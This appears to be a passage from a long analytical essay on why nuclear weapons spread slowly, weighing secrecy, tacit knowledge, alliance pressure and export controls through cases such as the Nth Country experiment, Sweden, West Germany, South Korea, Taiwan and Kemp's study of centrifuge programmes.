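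The British had more than documents to work from, since several of their scientists had worked on the Trinity bomb and they could ask Fuchs in person until 1950. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the British too tried to copy that bomb, but the work took longer than the Manhattan Project, ran into many practical problems and produced a significantly different design. Britain tested it in October 1952, six years after the cut-off.

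Defenders of secrecy can fairly say that the cut-off delayed Britain, because British engineers had to work out again what their American counterparts already knew, but Britain still built the bomb. The dates don't show how much of the six years was due to missing information, since postwar Britain was also short of money and materials. If information had been the only shortage, Britain would have finished faster than the Soviet Union, because it had better access to people from Los Alamos, but it took longer.

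### Skill that nobody can write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi use tacit knowledge to explain why these copies took so long. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is information in words or symbols, which people can store, copy and pass on by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be. Their example is riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but few could explain how, and nobody teaches a child with a long list of instructions.

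*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) argues that tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice rather than from documents, is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had expected otherwise. Eugene Wigner, later a Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to go to Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy once the material was available. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

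Experience still mattered decades later, when designers had elaborate computer simulations of nuclear explosions. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, insisted in interviews with MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis reports that the laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about fifty people at that level.

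Livermore's early failures are good evidence for the theory because secrecy cannot explain them. The laboratory opened in 1952, and its designers had access to all the written information at Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. However, the team had deliberately tried designs and materials unlike those of Los Alamos, so some of the failure may reflect ambition rather than inexperience. A team that copied an existing weapon would have been a fairer test.

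Pakistan may be an even better example. Dennis writes that, if news reports are right, China gave it the blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two. He judges that the gift had little effect on how quickly Pakistan built its own weapon, because its engineers still had to learn how to make one. Another possible explanation is that Pakistan was planning an arsenal and kept the uranium, which was enough for only two bombs, in reserve until it could produce more.

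MacKenzie and Spinardi's theory supports Wellerstein's view of documents, but it also supports the broader supply-side explanation. If weapons work depends on skill, a spy who steals the drawings doesn't get the skill needed to use them, and a newcomer has to develop it through years of trial and error. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a programme, but it will make early failures more frequent and the whole effort slower and more expensive, which gives diplomats more time. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if designers retired without training successors, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because rebuilding them would then be more like inventing them again than copying them.

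This complicates the verdict on secrecy, because clearances, separate compartments and bans on cooperation limit contact between people as well as access to documents. The Act of 1946 cut British scientists off from both American files and their American colleagues, and the colleagues may have been the greater loss. Wellerstein's claim is about information that can be written down, so secrecy may still have done some good by keeping people apart.

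People can carry skill across borders, however. Bernstein describes Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviets captured at the end of the war and set to work on gas centrifuges. Zippe had never seen one and started with only an antiquated model and some outdated literature. He produced a design that was orders of magnitude more efficient than the centrifuge Americans had tried during the war. The Soviets released him in 1956, and he took what he had learned to the centrifuge industry in the West. Dennis cites a more recent case in Iran, which appears from a 2011 IAEA report to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor.

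Tacit knowledge also becomes less of a barrier as manufacturers build it into machines. In the 1930s, a laboratory that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, usually had to hire someone who had worked with its inventor at Berkeley. Today companies can buy a sophisticated industrial accelerator. When the skill is built into the equipment, controlling sales matters more than controlling information. But MacKenzie and Spinardi write that Iraq, though very successful at buying key equipment, still needed time to learn how to operate it. When Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, it had not solved all the problems of making the fissile material or designing the weapon.

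### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 analysts spoke of the "Nth country problem", the possibility that an unknown number of further states might acquire nuclear weapons. That year the laboratory at Livermore ran an experiment to find out what a few capable physicists could achieve if they knew nothing of nuclear weapons and could use only unclassified technology, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

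The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the surviving records. The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon that, in small numbers, would significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid all classified information. They still needed security clearances, because any weapon design they produced would be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they created it.

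The organisers also tried to stop tacit knowledge from reaching the physicists. They could communicate only in writing with the committee of Livermore staff that oversaw their work. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the final report, explained that the rule was meant to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

The physicists chose the harder of the two types of bomb the United States used in 1945, because they thought it had more potential and found the problem more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers objected that a real government might have cared more about quick results. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one in 1966. The work took about three person-years, spread over almost three calendar years. In April 1967 they held a "hypothetical test", in which nobody built or exploded anything. Dobson and Selden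 did not learn whether their design would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore, when Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

This is strong evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy no longer protected the basic design of a fission weapon from a state with good physicists. It also puts a rough upper limit on the value of classified design information to such a state, since having every secret on the first day could have saved the team at most three person-years of work. In the model of parallel jobs, the secrets would not have given a government a weapon any sooner if making the fissile material took longer than the design work.

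Popular accounts make stronger claims. The summary of Stober (2003), *No Experience Necessary*, for example, states that three postdoctoral researchers "with no nuclear knowledge" could design a working atom bomb. But when officials at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not. Livermore had selected strictly, and Frank placed the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of published research to draw on, so their job was much easier than it would have been in 1944.

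The experiment also left out most of the work of a weapons programme. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had fissile material, explosives plants, workshops and testing facilities. One contributor to the report estimated that the main plutonium plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff, and called plutonium the major expense. Without these resources, a country with three good physicists could not have built the bomb they designed.

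### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1979 the American government went to court to protect a more closely guarded secret, how the hydrogen bomb works. Hydrogen bombs, also called thermonuclear weapons, get much of their energy from nuclear fusion and can be far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. Howard Morland, a journalist and activist with little training in physics and no security clearance, had written an article about them for the magazine *The Progressive*. He had interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Teller, who worked out the key idea with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1951. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, writes that Morland's drawings showed the idea accurately enough for the government to sue him, his editors and the publisher.

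The Department of Energy implied that Morland was right by suing, when it could have said nothing and hoped that the article would attract little notice. According to Jonathan Hunt's review in the collection by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, the editors wanted the fight because censorship would draw attention to their campaign against secrecy. Government lawyers also had trouble establishing what was still secret. "Nobody really knew, and nobody could know, what was out there," one of them admitted.

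The government abandoned the case, and the magazine printed the article that November. Hunt writes that an appeals court invalidated the whole concept of Restricted Data, but Wilson, Lebovic and Mistry all say the government dropped the case. The legal category survived, since the Department of Energy has used it in recent years to remove large parts of the Nth Country reports.

The case showed that an outsider could assemble a closely held idea from public sources. It showed much less about the spread of weapons, because the article explained an idea but did not provide the means to build anything. North Korea, the newest nuclear-armed state, first claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb in 2016, thirty-seven years after Morland's article and ten years after its own first nuclear test. The general idea was available in any library during that decade, so lack of it probably did not cause the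 delay.

### How defenders of secrecy can answer

Defenders of secrecy can object that a paper design is not a tested weapon. Frank, who had spent years designing real warheads, assessed Dobson and Selden's design. A foreign government would have had nobody like him to ask, so it would have had to test its bomb or rely on an untried design. Other paper designs have fared worse. In the mid-1970s John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, became famous for a design drawn partly from public documents, but Hans Bethe, a leading Manhattan Project physicist, saw it and called it worthless.

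The objection rightly challenges the popular claim that anyone can design a bomb, but it does little to support the case for secrecy. The paper designers mostly lacked testing and experience, which classified documents would not have supplied. The Livermore team of 1952, for example, failed twice even though it had the documents.

The argument for secrecy is stronger for advanced weapons. Dobson and Selden thought their fission design was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without one. Their bomb was also too big for a missile, although an aircraft or a truck could have carried it. A state that wants small warheads or hydrogen bombs therefore has more to learn, and classified test results may help it more. According to Shapin, the Teller–Ulam idea was one of the very few pieces of design knowledge that might have substantially reduced the American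 lead if it had reached an enemy.

But a secret of this kind is also unusually hard to protect. Wellerstein writes that someone could give away the hydrogen bomb idea "on the back of a napkin". In 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a top-secret document about it on an overnight train from Princeton to Washington, and searchers who took the sleeping car apart never found it. Researchers could also reach secret ideas independently. In 1969 Keith Brueckner, a physicist working with a private company on fusion energy, applied for three patents and learned that scientists in the hydrogen bomb programme had already had the same ideas, which were classified. By then all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT had tested thermonuclear weapons. Where secrecy did protect advanced designs, it affected the kinds of weapons nuclear-armed states had more than the number of such states.

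Wellerstein allows that secrecy should matter more for a technology that works as soon as someone copies it. He told D'Agostino that the code of a computer virus is the finished technology, so whoever copies it has the weapon. With most technologies, including nuclear weapons, someone still has to turn the information into practice, and a bomb also takes a huge industrial effort. His low estimate of the value of nuclear secrets rests on this difference, so it would not carry over to something like a virus.

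The hardest reply to assess is that successful secrecy leaves little evidence. Historians can study Fuchs and Morland because their information got out, but they cannot easily study a government that considered a bomb, found that it did not know enough and lost interest. Even where a programme existed, the cause of its failure can be hard to identify. The political scientist Jacques Hymans blames bad management for many slow programmes, but a lack of vital information would also produce years of failed experiments. Government reviewers have removed from the Nth Country reports the list of open sources, the main conclusions and the details of "possible security leaks" that the physicists noticed during their work. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the design came from public literature alone.

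This reply gives a reason for uncertainty but no evidence that secrecy worked. A poor state with few physicists might well have given up for lack of information, although it would probably also have lacked the money and the plants. That explanation does not fit Belgium, Canada or Switzerland, which the National Planning Association in 1960 ranked among the countries most able to build a bomb. All three had physicists as capable as Dobson and Selden, access to the same open literature and enough money to build a reactor.

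## The case that most states chose not to build the bomb or were pressed not to

Many more states could have built nuclear weapons than did. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, cites an estimate that about thirty countries then had the industry and scientific expertise to build them in a crash programme. Robichaud argues in Asterisk that the great majority of states weighed the costs and benefits, decided against the bomb and kept to that decision.

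The main objection to this demand-side explanation is that the controls were among the burdens states weighed when deciding whether to build a bomb. Robichaud himself writes that treaty rules, safeguards and export controls increased "the expense, time, and risk to build a bomb".

Suppose a government values the bomb at *B* and expects building it to lose the country *P* in alliances, trade and reputation. Building it would cost *C* if the government could buy everything it needed, and secrecy and export controls add *X* to that cost. The government builds the bomb if *B* is greater than *C* + *X* + *P*, so the controls change the outcome only when *B* lies between *C* + *P* and *C* + *P* + *X*. A government with a lower *B* would decline even if suppliers sold freely, and one with a higher *B* builds the bomb anyway.

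Allies can change both *B* and *P*. A security guarantee lowers *B* because a protected state has less need of its own weapon, while an ally's threat to leave raises *P*. Restraint in the historical record includes both free choices by governments that never wanted the bomb and decisions to give it up under pressure to keep an ally.

### Three models of why states want the bomb

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued against a near-consensus that states seek nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat they cannot meet in another way. He calls this view the security model. It implies a chain reaction, in which the Soviet Union responded to the American bomb, India to China's and Pakistan to India's. A state too weak to build its own bomb can rely on a nuclear-armed ally, but it will worry about whether the ally would risk nuclear retaliation to defend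 it.

Sagan thinks much of the evidence for this model is weak. Leaders have an interest in claiming that their decisions served national security, and scholars often start from a decision and work backwards to a threat they assume caused it. France is his best counterexample. It is usually said to have built the bomb because it doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for Paris. But West Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Switzerland, Belgium, Norway and Sweden faced a similar Soviet threat and had at least as much reason to doubt the Americans, and they did not build one.

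Sagan's domestic politics model starts with the people inside a state who gain from a weapons programme, such as nuclear scientists, military officers and politicians who need votes. India took ten years to respond to China's 1964 test, although American intelligence thought India could have tested by the late 1960s. During those years one head of its Atomic Energy Commission lobbied for the bomb and his successor halted the preparations. When Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test, she consulted a small circle of advisers and scientists, and her defence minister reportedly heard of the final decision ten days before the explosion. India was in a recession, with riots and a rail strike, and her public support rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admits that nobody has firm evidence of her motives.

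The model also offers another explanation of South Africa's nuclear decisions. Their timing fits poorly with the account President F. W. de Klerk gave parliament in 1993, that the country had built its bombs against a Soviet threat that had since ended. The prime minister approved the first devices in 1974, before Cuban troops arrived in Angola, and de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling them in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell. De Klerk's government also burned the programme's records. Sagan infers that it feared leaving the weapons to the African National Congress, which was likely to take power.

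The norms model treats the bomb as a symbol of what kind of state a country is. Charles de Gaulle, who led France when it first tested, saw it as a mark of independence and great-power rank. Sagan argues that the NPT had changed what earned prestige by the 1990s, and Ukraine shows the effect. Support among Ukrainians for keeping the Soviet weapons on their soil rose from 18% in May 1992 to as much as 45% in summer 1993, but parliament voted to join the treaty in November 1994. Keeping the weapons would have put Ukraine in the company of North Korea and Iraq, and the treaty made it easier for Western governments to threaten economic penalties together. But Ukraine could not launch these weapons itself, so it gave up less than a working arsenal.

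Etel Solingen, another political scientist, has a more specific domestic explanation, which Sagan applies to Argentina and Brazil. Leaders whose supporters include banks, exporters and others who need access to foreign markets tend to give up nuclear programmes, because these cost money and cause trouble abroad. Both countries ran programmes in the 1970s that could eventually have produced weapons, and in 1990 they jointly renounced them. The security model does not easily explain the timing, since Argentina had lost a war to nuclear-armed Britain in 1982 and, on that model, should have wanted a bomb more. Solingen's explanation fits better, because civilian governments with liberalising supporters had replaced the generals.

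Defenders of the security model have replied to Sagan. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* compares several case histories and concludes that domestic politics and norms matter but that security concerns shape both. Sagan claims only that each model explains some cases well and others badly. Policy is difficult as a result, because a measure that helps under one model can do harm under another. For example, an American threat to use nuclear weapons first reassures allies, but it also suggests that such threats are normal for a great power.

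### Sweden

Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, had a nuclear programme by 1968 that could have produced weapons within a few years, according to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010). Work had begun within weeks of Hiroshima, when the military leadership asked the national defence research agency for a report. In 1949 the agency and the government-controlled nuclear company, AB Atomenergi, agreed to design the civilian power programme so that it could also supply a weapons programme. The goal was 100 tactical weapons, mainly for use against an invading army.

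Swedish leaders wanted the bomb at first. The commander-in-chief argued for it publicly in 1954, and Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969, initially agreed. But his party was split, and its women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the bomb's strongest opponent. Erlander kept postponing the decision. In 1958 parliament funded "protection research", which was officially the study of how to defend Sweden against nuclear attack but in practice also covered weapon design.

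The delay gave opponents time to organise. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, reports that 40% of Swedes favoured nuclear weapons in 1957 and 36% opposed them. By 1965, 17% were in favour and 69% against. The armed forces also lost their enthusiasm, partly because the army and navy expected the air force to take most of the nuclear budget, while the air force feared losing money for its new fighter aircraft. Erlander began to have doubts in 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable.

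The United States also applied pressure. By 1960 it firmly opposed a Swedish bomb, and Sweden depended on American missile technology. That year an American policy document said that the United States should be prepared to help if the Soviet bloc attacked only Sweden. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government about this policy, but Swedish commanders seem to have concluded that the American nuclear umbrella now covered them. Arms Control Wonk (2009) describes another hint of secret cooperation, which the historian Wilhelm Agrell noted. In the late 1960s Sweden lengthened several runways to take strategic bombers, which its air force did not have. But few primary sources confirm such ties.

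The Swedish case partly supports the objection about costs. Because American export controls were strict, Swedish planners concluded that they had to be self-sufficient and chose heavy-water reactors, which run on natural uranium. According to the Stimson Center's *Atomic Bombast*, everything was in place for a Swedish bomb by the late 1950s. But Jonter writes that in 1968 the country still lacked the reprocessing plant and supply of heavy water it needed to make plutonium in quantity.

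However, the most effective American supply-side measure was to cut the price of enriched uranium at the end of the 1950s, on condition that buyers did not use it for weapons. This made light-water reactors, whose used fuel is a poorer source of weapons-grade plutonium, cheaper than Sweden's own heavy-water design. Once the power industry switched to light-water reactors, a weapons programme would have had to pay for its own reactors instead of sharing the industry's. The controls therefore raised the price of a Swedish bomb, but Erlander's doubts and the change in public opinion were mostly about whether a bomb would make Sweden safer.

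### West Germany

West Germany had a formal guarantee and still wanted access to nuclear weapons. In 1954 it promised its allies not to build them on its own territory, but the promise did not cover building them elsewhere. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) describes how Konrad Adenauer, the country's first chancellor, later joined France and Italy in a short-lived project to develop them. Adenauer also suggested to President Kennedy that the promise might lapse if circumstances changed.

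Lanoszka traces this interest to doubts about America's troop commitment. In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the army by a third. Adenauer wrote to the American secretary of state that Europe was "losing confidence in the reliability of the United States". He valued American soldiers in Germany more than written promises, because an attack that killed them would probably bring the United States into the war. He also cared about status, since Britain had the bomb and France was about to get it.

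Gene Gerzhoy argues that American pressure ended these ambitions. According to the summary of his *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a patron may need to threaten a client with military abandonment as well as protect it. Miller (2016) sets out the reasoning in *Article Review 50*. A client in a dangerous region can never be sure that its patron will still be there in twenty years, so it wants both the guarantee and a bomb. This explains why twelve of the twenty-seven American clients in the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons despite American protection. The patron responds by threatening to leave if the client continues and promising to stay if it stops. The threat works if the client depends heavily on the patron for its defence.

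Lanoszka disputes that coercion was decisive. He argues that if fear of abandonment made West Germany want the bomb, threatening to abandon the country should have made it want the bomb more. He also doubts that the United States had much leverage. For years it pressed West Germany to offset the cost of American troops there by buying American weapons, hinting that the troops might otherwise leave. Yet in the first year of the 1964 agreement, West Germany paid only $267 million of a promised $1.14 billion.

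That evidence is indirect, because a government might well be slow to pay for weapons it did not want and still give up a nuclear option to keep its protector. Lanoszka himself says that the United States got West Germany to sign the 1963 test-ban treaty, which dismayed West German leaders. The date of the final decision supports his side better. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969, a month after Willy Brandt became chancellor with a policy of improving relations with the Soviet bloc. American pressure probably kept West Germany from going nuclear through the 1960s, while Brandt's aims explain why it renounced the option when it did.

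Export controls explain little of this. By 1976 West Germany had seven power reactors working, twelve under construction, and its own enrichment and reprocessing technology, some of which it was selling to Brazil. It was less capable in the 1950s, which may be one reason Adenauer turned to France. But it gave up the idea of a bomb over the same years that it became able to make fissile material, the opposite of what one would expect if a lack of supply had been the obstacle.

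### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions there in 1971. President Park Chung-hee feared that the rest would follow. His government had little of what it needed for the programme, so it arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Between 1974 and 1976 the United States pressed South Korea to drop the purchase and ratify the NPT, and South Korea did both. In an opinion article for The Cipher Brief, a former American intelligence official expresses the common view that the United States forced South Korea to cancel its programme in 1976.

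Lanoszka accepts that the pressure worked, but he thinks South Korea was an easy target because its programme was at an early stage. He also points out that the success did not last. Jimmy Carter promised in his 1976 campaign to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea, and fears of a South Korean bomb returned. In 1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could solve the problem by giving his country the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. South Korea was already under the American umbrella and had American nuclear weapons on its soil. Carter dropped the withdrawal, but South Korea went on violating safeguards into the early 1980s.

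The cancelled French plant is the best evidence in these four cases for the objection about costs. South Korea could not have quickly built an equivalent, and without one it had no plutonium. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not issue its guidelines until 1978, and France had been willing to sell. The sale failed because the United States had influence over South Korea, which needed American loans for its power reactors and American troops. In this case the United States denied supply by pressuring its ally, and the alliance made that possible.

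Taiwan followed a similar course over a longer period. Its government began work on a bomb after China's test in 1964, and in 1969 it ordered a research reactor from Canada of the type that made the plutonium for India's explosion. American officials discovered work on reprocessing and made Taiwan stop it in 1976 and 1977. The United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979 and ended their defence treaty the following year. Taiwan secretly resumed the work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of its nuclear research institute and a source for the CIA, fled to the United States. The United States then made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

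Taiwan had obtained its most important piece of equipment through ordinary trade, so export controls did little to stop its weapons programme in the early years. American pressure did more, along with a spy who could report what inspectors had not found. Taiwan gave in twice. By the second time it had lost its formal American guarantee, but it still had nobody except the United States to rely on against China. Both governments also partly fit Solingen's argument. Their dependence on exports did not keep them from starting a programme, but it made angering the United States very expensive.

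Lanoszka concludes from such cases that it is easier for a state to prevent an ally's interest in nuclear weapons than to end it, and that the ally's economic and technological dependence is more effective leverage than threats to withdraw troops. Miller thinks the United States gained a reputation for enforcing nonproliferation only in the 1970s, through its treatment of South Korea and Taiwan, and that this reputation may have deterred later programmes. Lanoszka replies that American officials applied the pressure quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan, and that it is therefore unclear who could have learned from it.

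### Motive and opportunity

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that a state gets the bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity to build it. In their theory, a state is willing only if it faces a serious threat that it can't rely on an ally to deal with. To have the opportunity, it must survive the years before the bomb is ready, when an enemy has a reason to attack. It can do that if it is strong compared with its enemies or if an ally protects it while it builds.

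By this account, many states lacked either the security to build the bomb or a strong reason to. Weak states without an ally wanted it but risked an attack if they tried to build it. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, for example. Weak states with a reliable ally could have built it safely but had less reason to. The states with both a reason to build and enough security to do so were strong states under threat, such as the Soviet Union, and states whose ally protected them against some of the threats they feared but not all, such as Pakistan.

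Miller objects that Debs and Monteiro's theory cannot explain West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons. West Germany's only serious threat was the Soviet Union, which also threatened the United States. The United States had promised to defend West Germany, stationed hundreds of thousands of troops there and given West German soldiers physical access to American nuclear weapons. If, as Miller suggests, no American guarantee was ever stronger, then West Germany's interest shows that a government's willingness to seek the bomb depends on what it fears an ally may do later as well as on what the ally does now. Debs and Monteiro's account is more convincing about why West Germany stopped, and on that point it agrees with Gerzhoy's.

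### Cooperation between the superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union competed on almost everything else, but each wanted to keep the bomb from the other's allies and, with some exceptions, from its own. Robichaud calls this a "tacit partnership". Negotiations on what became the NPT began in earnest in Geneva in 1965. The United States restrained West Germany, which the Soviets feared most, while the Soviet Union restrained Eastern Europe. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe this as collusion, in which the two strongest powers agreed to limit a weapon they both had and each restrained its own clients.

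As part of the bargain for the treaty, the United States had to give up the Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear force with crews from several member states that it had proposed in the early 1960s. The force would have given West Germany a share in decisions without a bomb of its own. The Soviet Union and its allies attacked the plan as a way of arming the Germans, and the United States quietly dropped it between late 1964 and early 1965. According to Miller, Gerzhoy's own evidence suggests that this weakened West Germany's trust in American promises and led it to consider nuclear weapons again.

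Scholars disagree about how far stopping the spread of nuclear weapons guided American policy. The historian Francis Gavin groups treaties, guarantees, sanctions and threats of force as "strategies of inhibition". According to Lanoszka, Gavin concludes that preventing proliferation was as central to American strategy as containing the Soviet Union. Lanoszka himself thinks it may often have been a by-product of other goals. In his view, the United States opposed a South Korean bomb partly to keep the peninsula stable while it sought better relations with China, and it put less pressure on Japan than it could have.

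Soviet allies seem to have tried to get nuclear weapons less often than American allies. By the 1970s, five of fourteen NATO allies had at least considered nuclear weapons, compared with one of seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact (Romania). Moscow had more direct control over its allies, so the comparison does not show that Soviet guarantees were more believable. Cooperation between the superpowers achieved much less with states that depended on neither for their survival. China built the bomb after falling out with the Soviet Union, and India did so as a non-aligned state.

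### Demand among American allies today

If guarantees reduced demand for nuclear weapons, doubts about them should increase it, and there are signs that they have. The Cipher Brief reported in May 2026 that recent polls in South Korea consistently found more than 70% support for an independent nuclear arsenal. It attributes this support to the growth of North Korea's arsenal, and adds that Japan, which has a large stock of plutonium from its power industry, now discusses the question more openly. The article does not name the pollsters or give their questions.

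Polls have been a poor guide to what governments do. Ukraine gave up its weapons soon after support for keeping them peaked at 45%, and Sweden did not decide to build in 1957, when more people were for the bomb than against it. Poll respondents also do not have to bear the loss of an ally or of export markets. Still, 70% is far higher than support in either country, and it removes one obstacle Erlander faced. South Korea is also much more capable than it was under Park, although as of 2018, according to Lanoszka, its agreements with the United States still barred it from reprocessing.

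The debate in Europe has mostly been about finding another protector. In February 2025 Friedrich Merz, soon to be chancellor, said that Germany should discuss with Britain and France whether their nuclear protection could cover it. In March President Emmanuel Macron offered to open a debate on using French weapons to protect European allies, and in July Britain and France agreed that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, went further and told parliament that Poland should explore options related to nuclear weapons. There were also rumours about a Swedish nuclear weapons programme, but *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program* (Allen, 2025) quotes the supreme commander, Michael Claesson, as saying that there was "no plan to restart that right now".

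The European proposals would replace part of an American guarantee with a French or British one. The security model predicts this of states that fear abandonment but would rather not pay for their own bomb. However, a French promise raises the same doubt that de Gaulle had about an American one. The Cipher Brief article also predicts that Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Turkey would pursue nuclear weapons if Iran acquired them. Yusuf's survey of past forecasts is a reason to treat that prediction with caution.

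## Whether export controls stopped or slowed weapons programmes

An export control can delay a nuclear weapons programme only if the state needs something from abroad that it cannot soon make, replace or smuggle in. In the 1940s, most states would have needed a great deal of help to enrich uranium. The American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. A gas centrifuge plant can do the same job on a far smaller scale. How much export controls can still achieve therefore depends largely on how hard centrifuges are to make. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to work this out from the historical record.

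### Twenty centrifuge programmes

Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) compares centrifuge development in twenty countries. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen of them, including Pakistan and Iran, and studied the centrifuge's technical requirements. He also used formerly secret American and British government studies. He wanted a broad sample because policymakers tend to draw lessons from the latest smuggling scandal, and such scandals leave out states that did not smuggle.

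Seventeen of the twenty countries Kemp examined began with small, simple centrifuges that largely escape export controls, and fourteen needed no foreign help to develop a centrifuge suitable for making weapons. These counts come from his chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, which the US Army War College published in June 2014. Nextgov quotes Kemp's view that "many or most of today's developing countries" could match the resources those fourteen used.

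Those resources were modest. The programmes with known dates took about two years on average to get from scratch to a design ready for mass production. The American and British programmes that began in 1960 took about fifteen months, with no more than fifteen technical staff and almost no relevant experience. Australia's programme was the slowest, at almost six years, but it never had more than six people working on it.

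Kemp's article, quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), puts the price of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year at "as little as $20 million" in 2014. In his chapter, Kemp estimates that the centrifuges alone would cost less than $10 million, based on a German firm's asking price for a small batch around 1960, adjusted for inflation. He thinks the building, piping and control systems might cost more than the centrifuges. The estimate is thus an extrapolation from an old price, not what any government is known to have paid for a plant.

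In Kemp's account, the technical barrier once held, then fell during the 1970s and 1980s. Until the late 1950s only a small circle of experts knew how the successful Soviet centrifuge worked. Then the United States hired Gernot Zippe, the engineer who had worked on it as a prisoner, and published his reports while keeping its own centrifuge research secret. In 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter and John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, tried to repair the damage by persuading Western European allies to put centrifuge work under secrecy and export controls, according to the National Security Archive. Every Western programme agreed, Kemp writes, but the reports were already in circulation, and within a decade nine countries had successful centrifuge programmes. Better machine tools, more published engineering and cheap computers later brought the technology within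 reach of many more.

This history offers some support for secrecy, because nearly all the new programmes of the 1960s and 1970s worked from the published American reports. They were "without foreign assistance" only in the sense that they had no foreign engineers or equipment. If the United States had classified Zippe's work in 1958, some of the fourteen might have taken years longer. Once the design was public, export controls could do little to stop a country from building the centrifuge from ordinary goods.

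### Making a centrifuge is not running a plant

Kemp's two-year average covers only the time until a country has a design it can mass-produce. To make material for a bomb, the country must then build many centrifuges, connect them and keep them running. Kemp considers this a larger but technically easier job, and points out that the British hired unskilled workers, whom he calls "milkmen", to assemble parts for their first pilot plant. But most countries that developed centrifuges never tried to make weapons material, so their histories are weak evidence of how hard this later stage is.

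Brazil's programme suggests that the later stage can be expensive. It began in 1979 with perhaps ten to twenty people, and in 1987 the president announced that it had enriched uranium. José Goldemberg, a former Brazilian secretary for science and technology, estimated that development had cost about $250 million by 2005. That money paid for a larger effort and better machines than a single bomb would require, but the sum is more than ten times Kemp's figure for a minimal plant.

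The sample also leaves out countries that never started. A government that considered centrifuges but decided it could not obtain what it needed would not appear among the twenty. By a rough count, eleven of the twenty were already industrialised when they began, including Britain, Japan and Sweden. Even if all eleven are among the fourteen that succeeded alone, at least three others did as well, so the finding does not rest entirely on rich countries. But three cases are weak evidence that nearly any state could succeed alone. Most of these programmes also had an officially peaceful purpose and could buy ordinary tools and materials without raising suspicion. A state that suppliers already distrusted would find this harder.

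Kemp accepts part of this. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reviewed Kemp's article in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, which puts the number of countries that succeeded alone at thirteen instead of fourteen. He reports Kemp's view that controls still make the work harder, because a state has to develop the technology itself and spend time fixing whatever goes wrong. Controls can also keep it from building high-performance machines. Kemp and the defenders of export controls therefore agree that the controls cause some delay, but disagree about whether it is long enough to matter.

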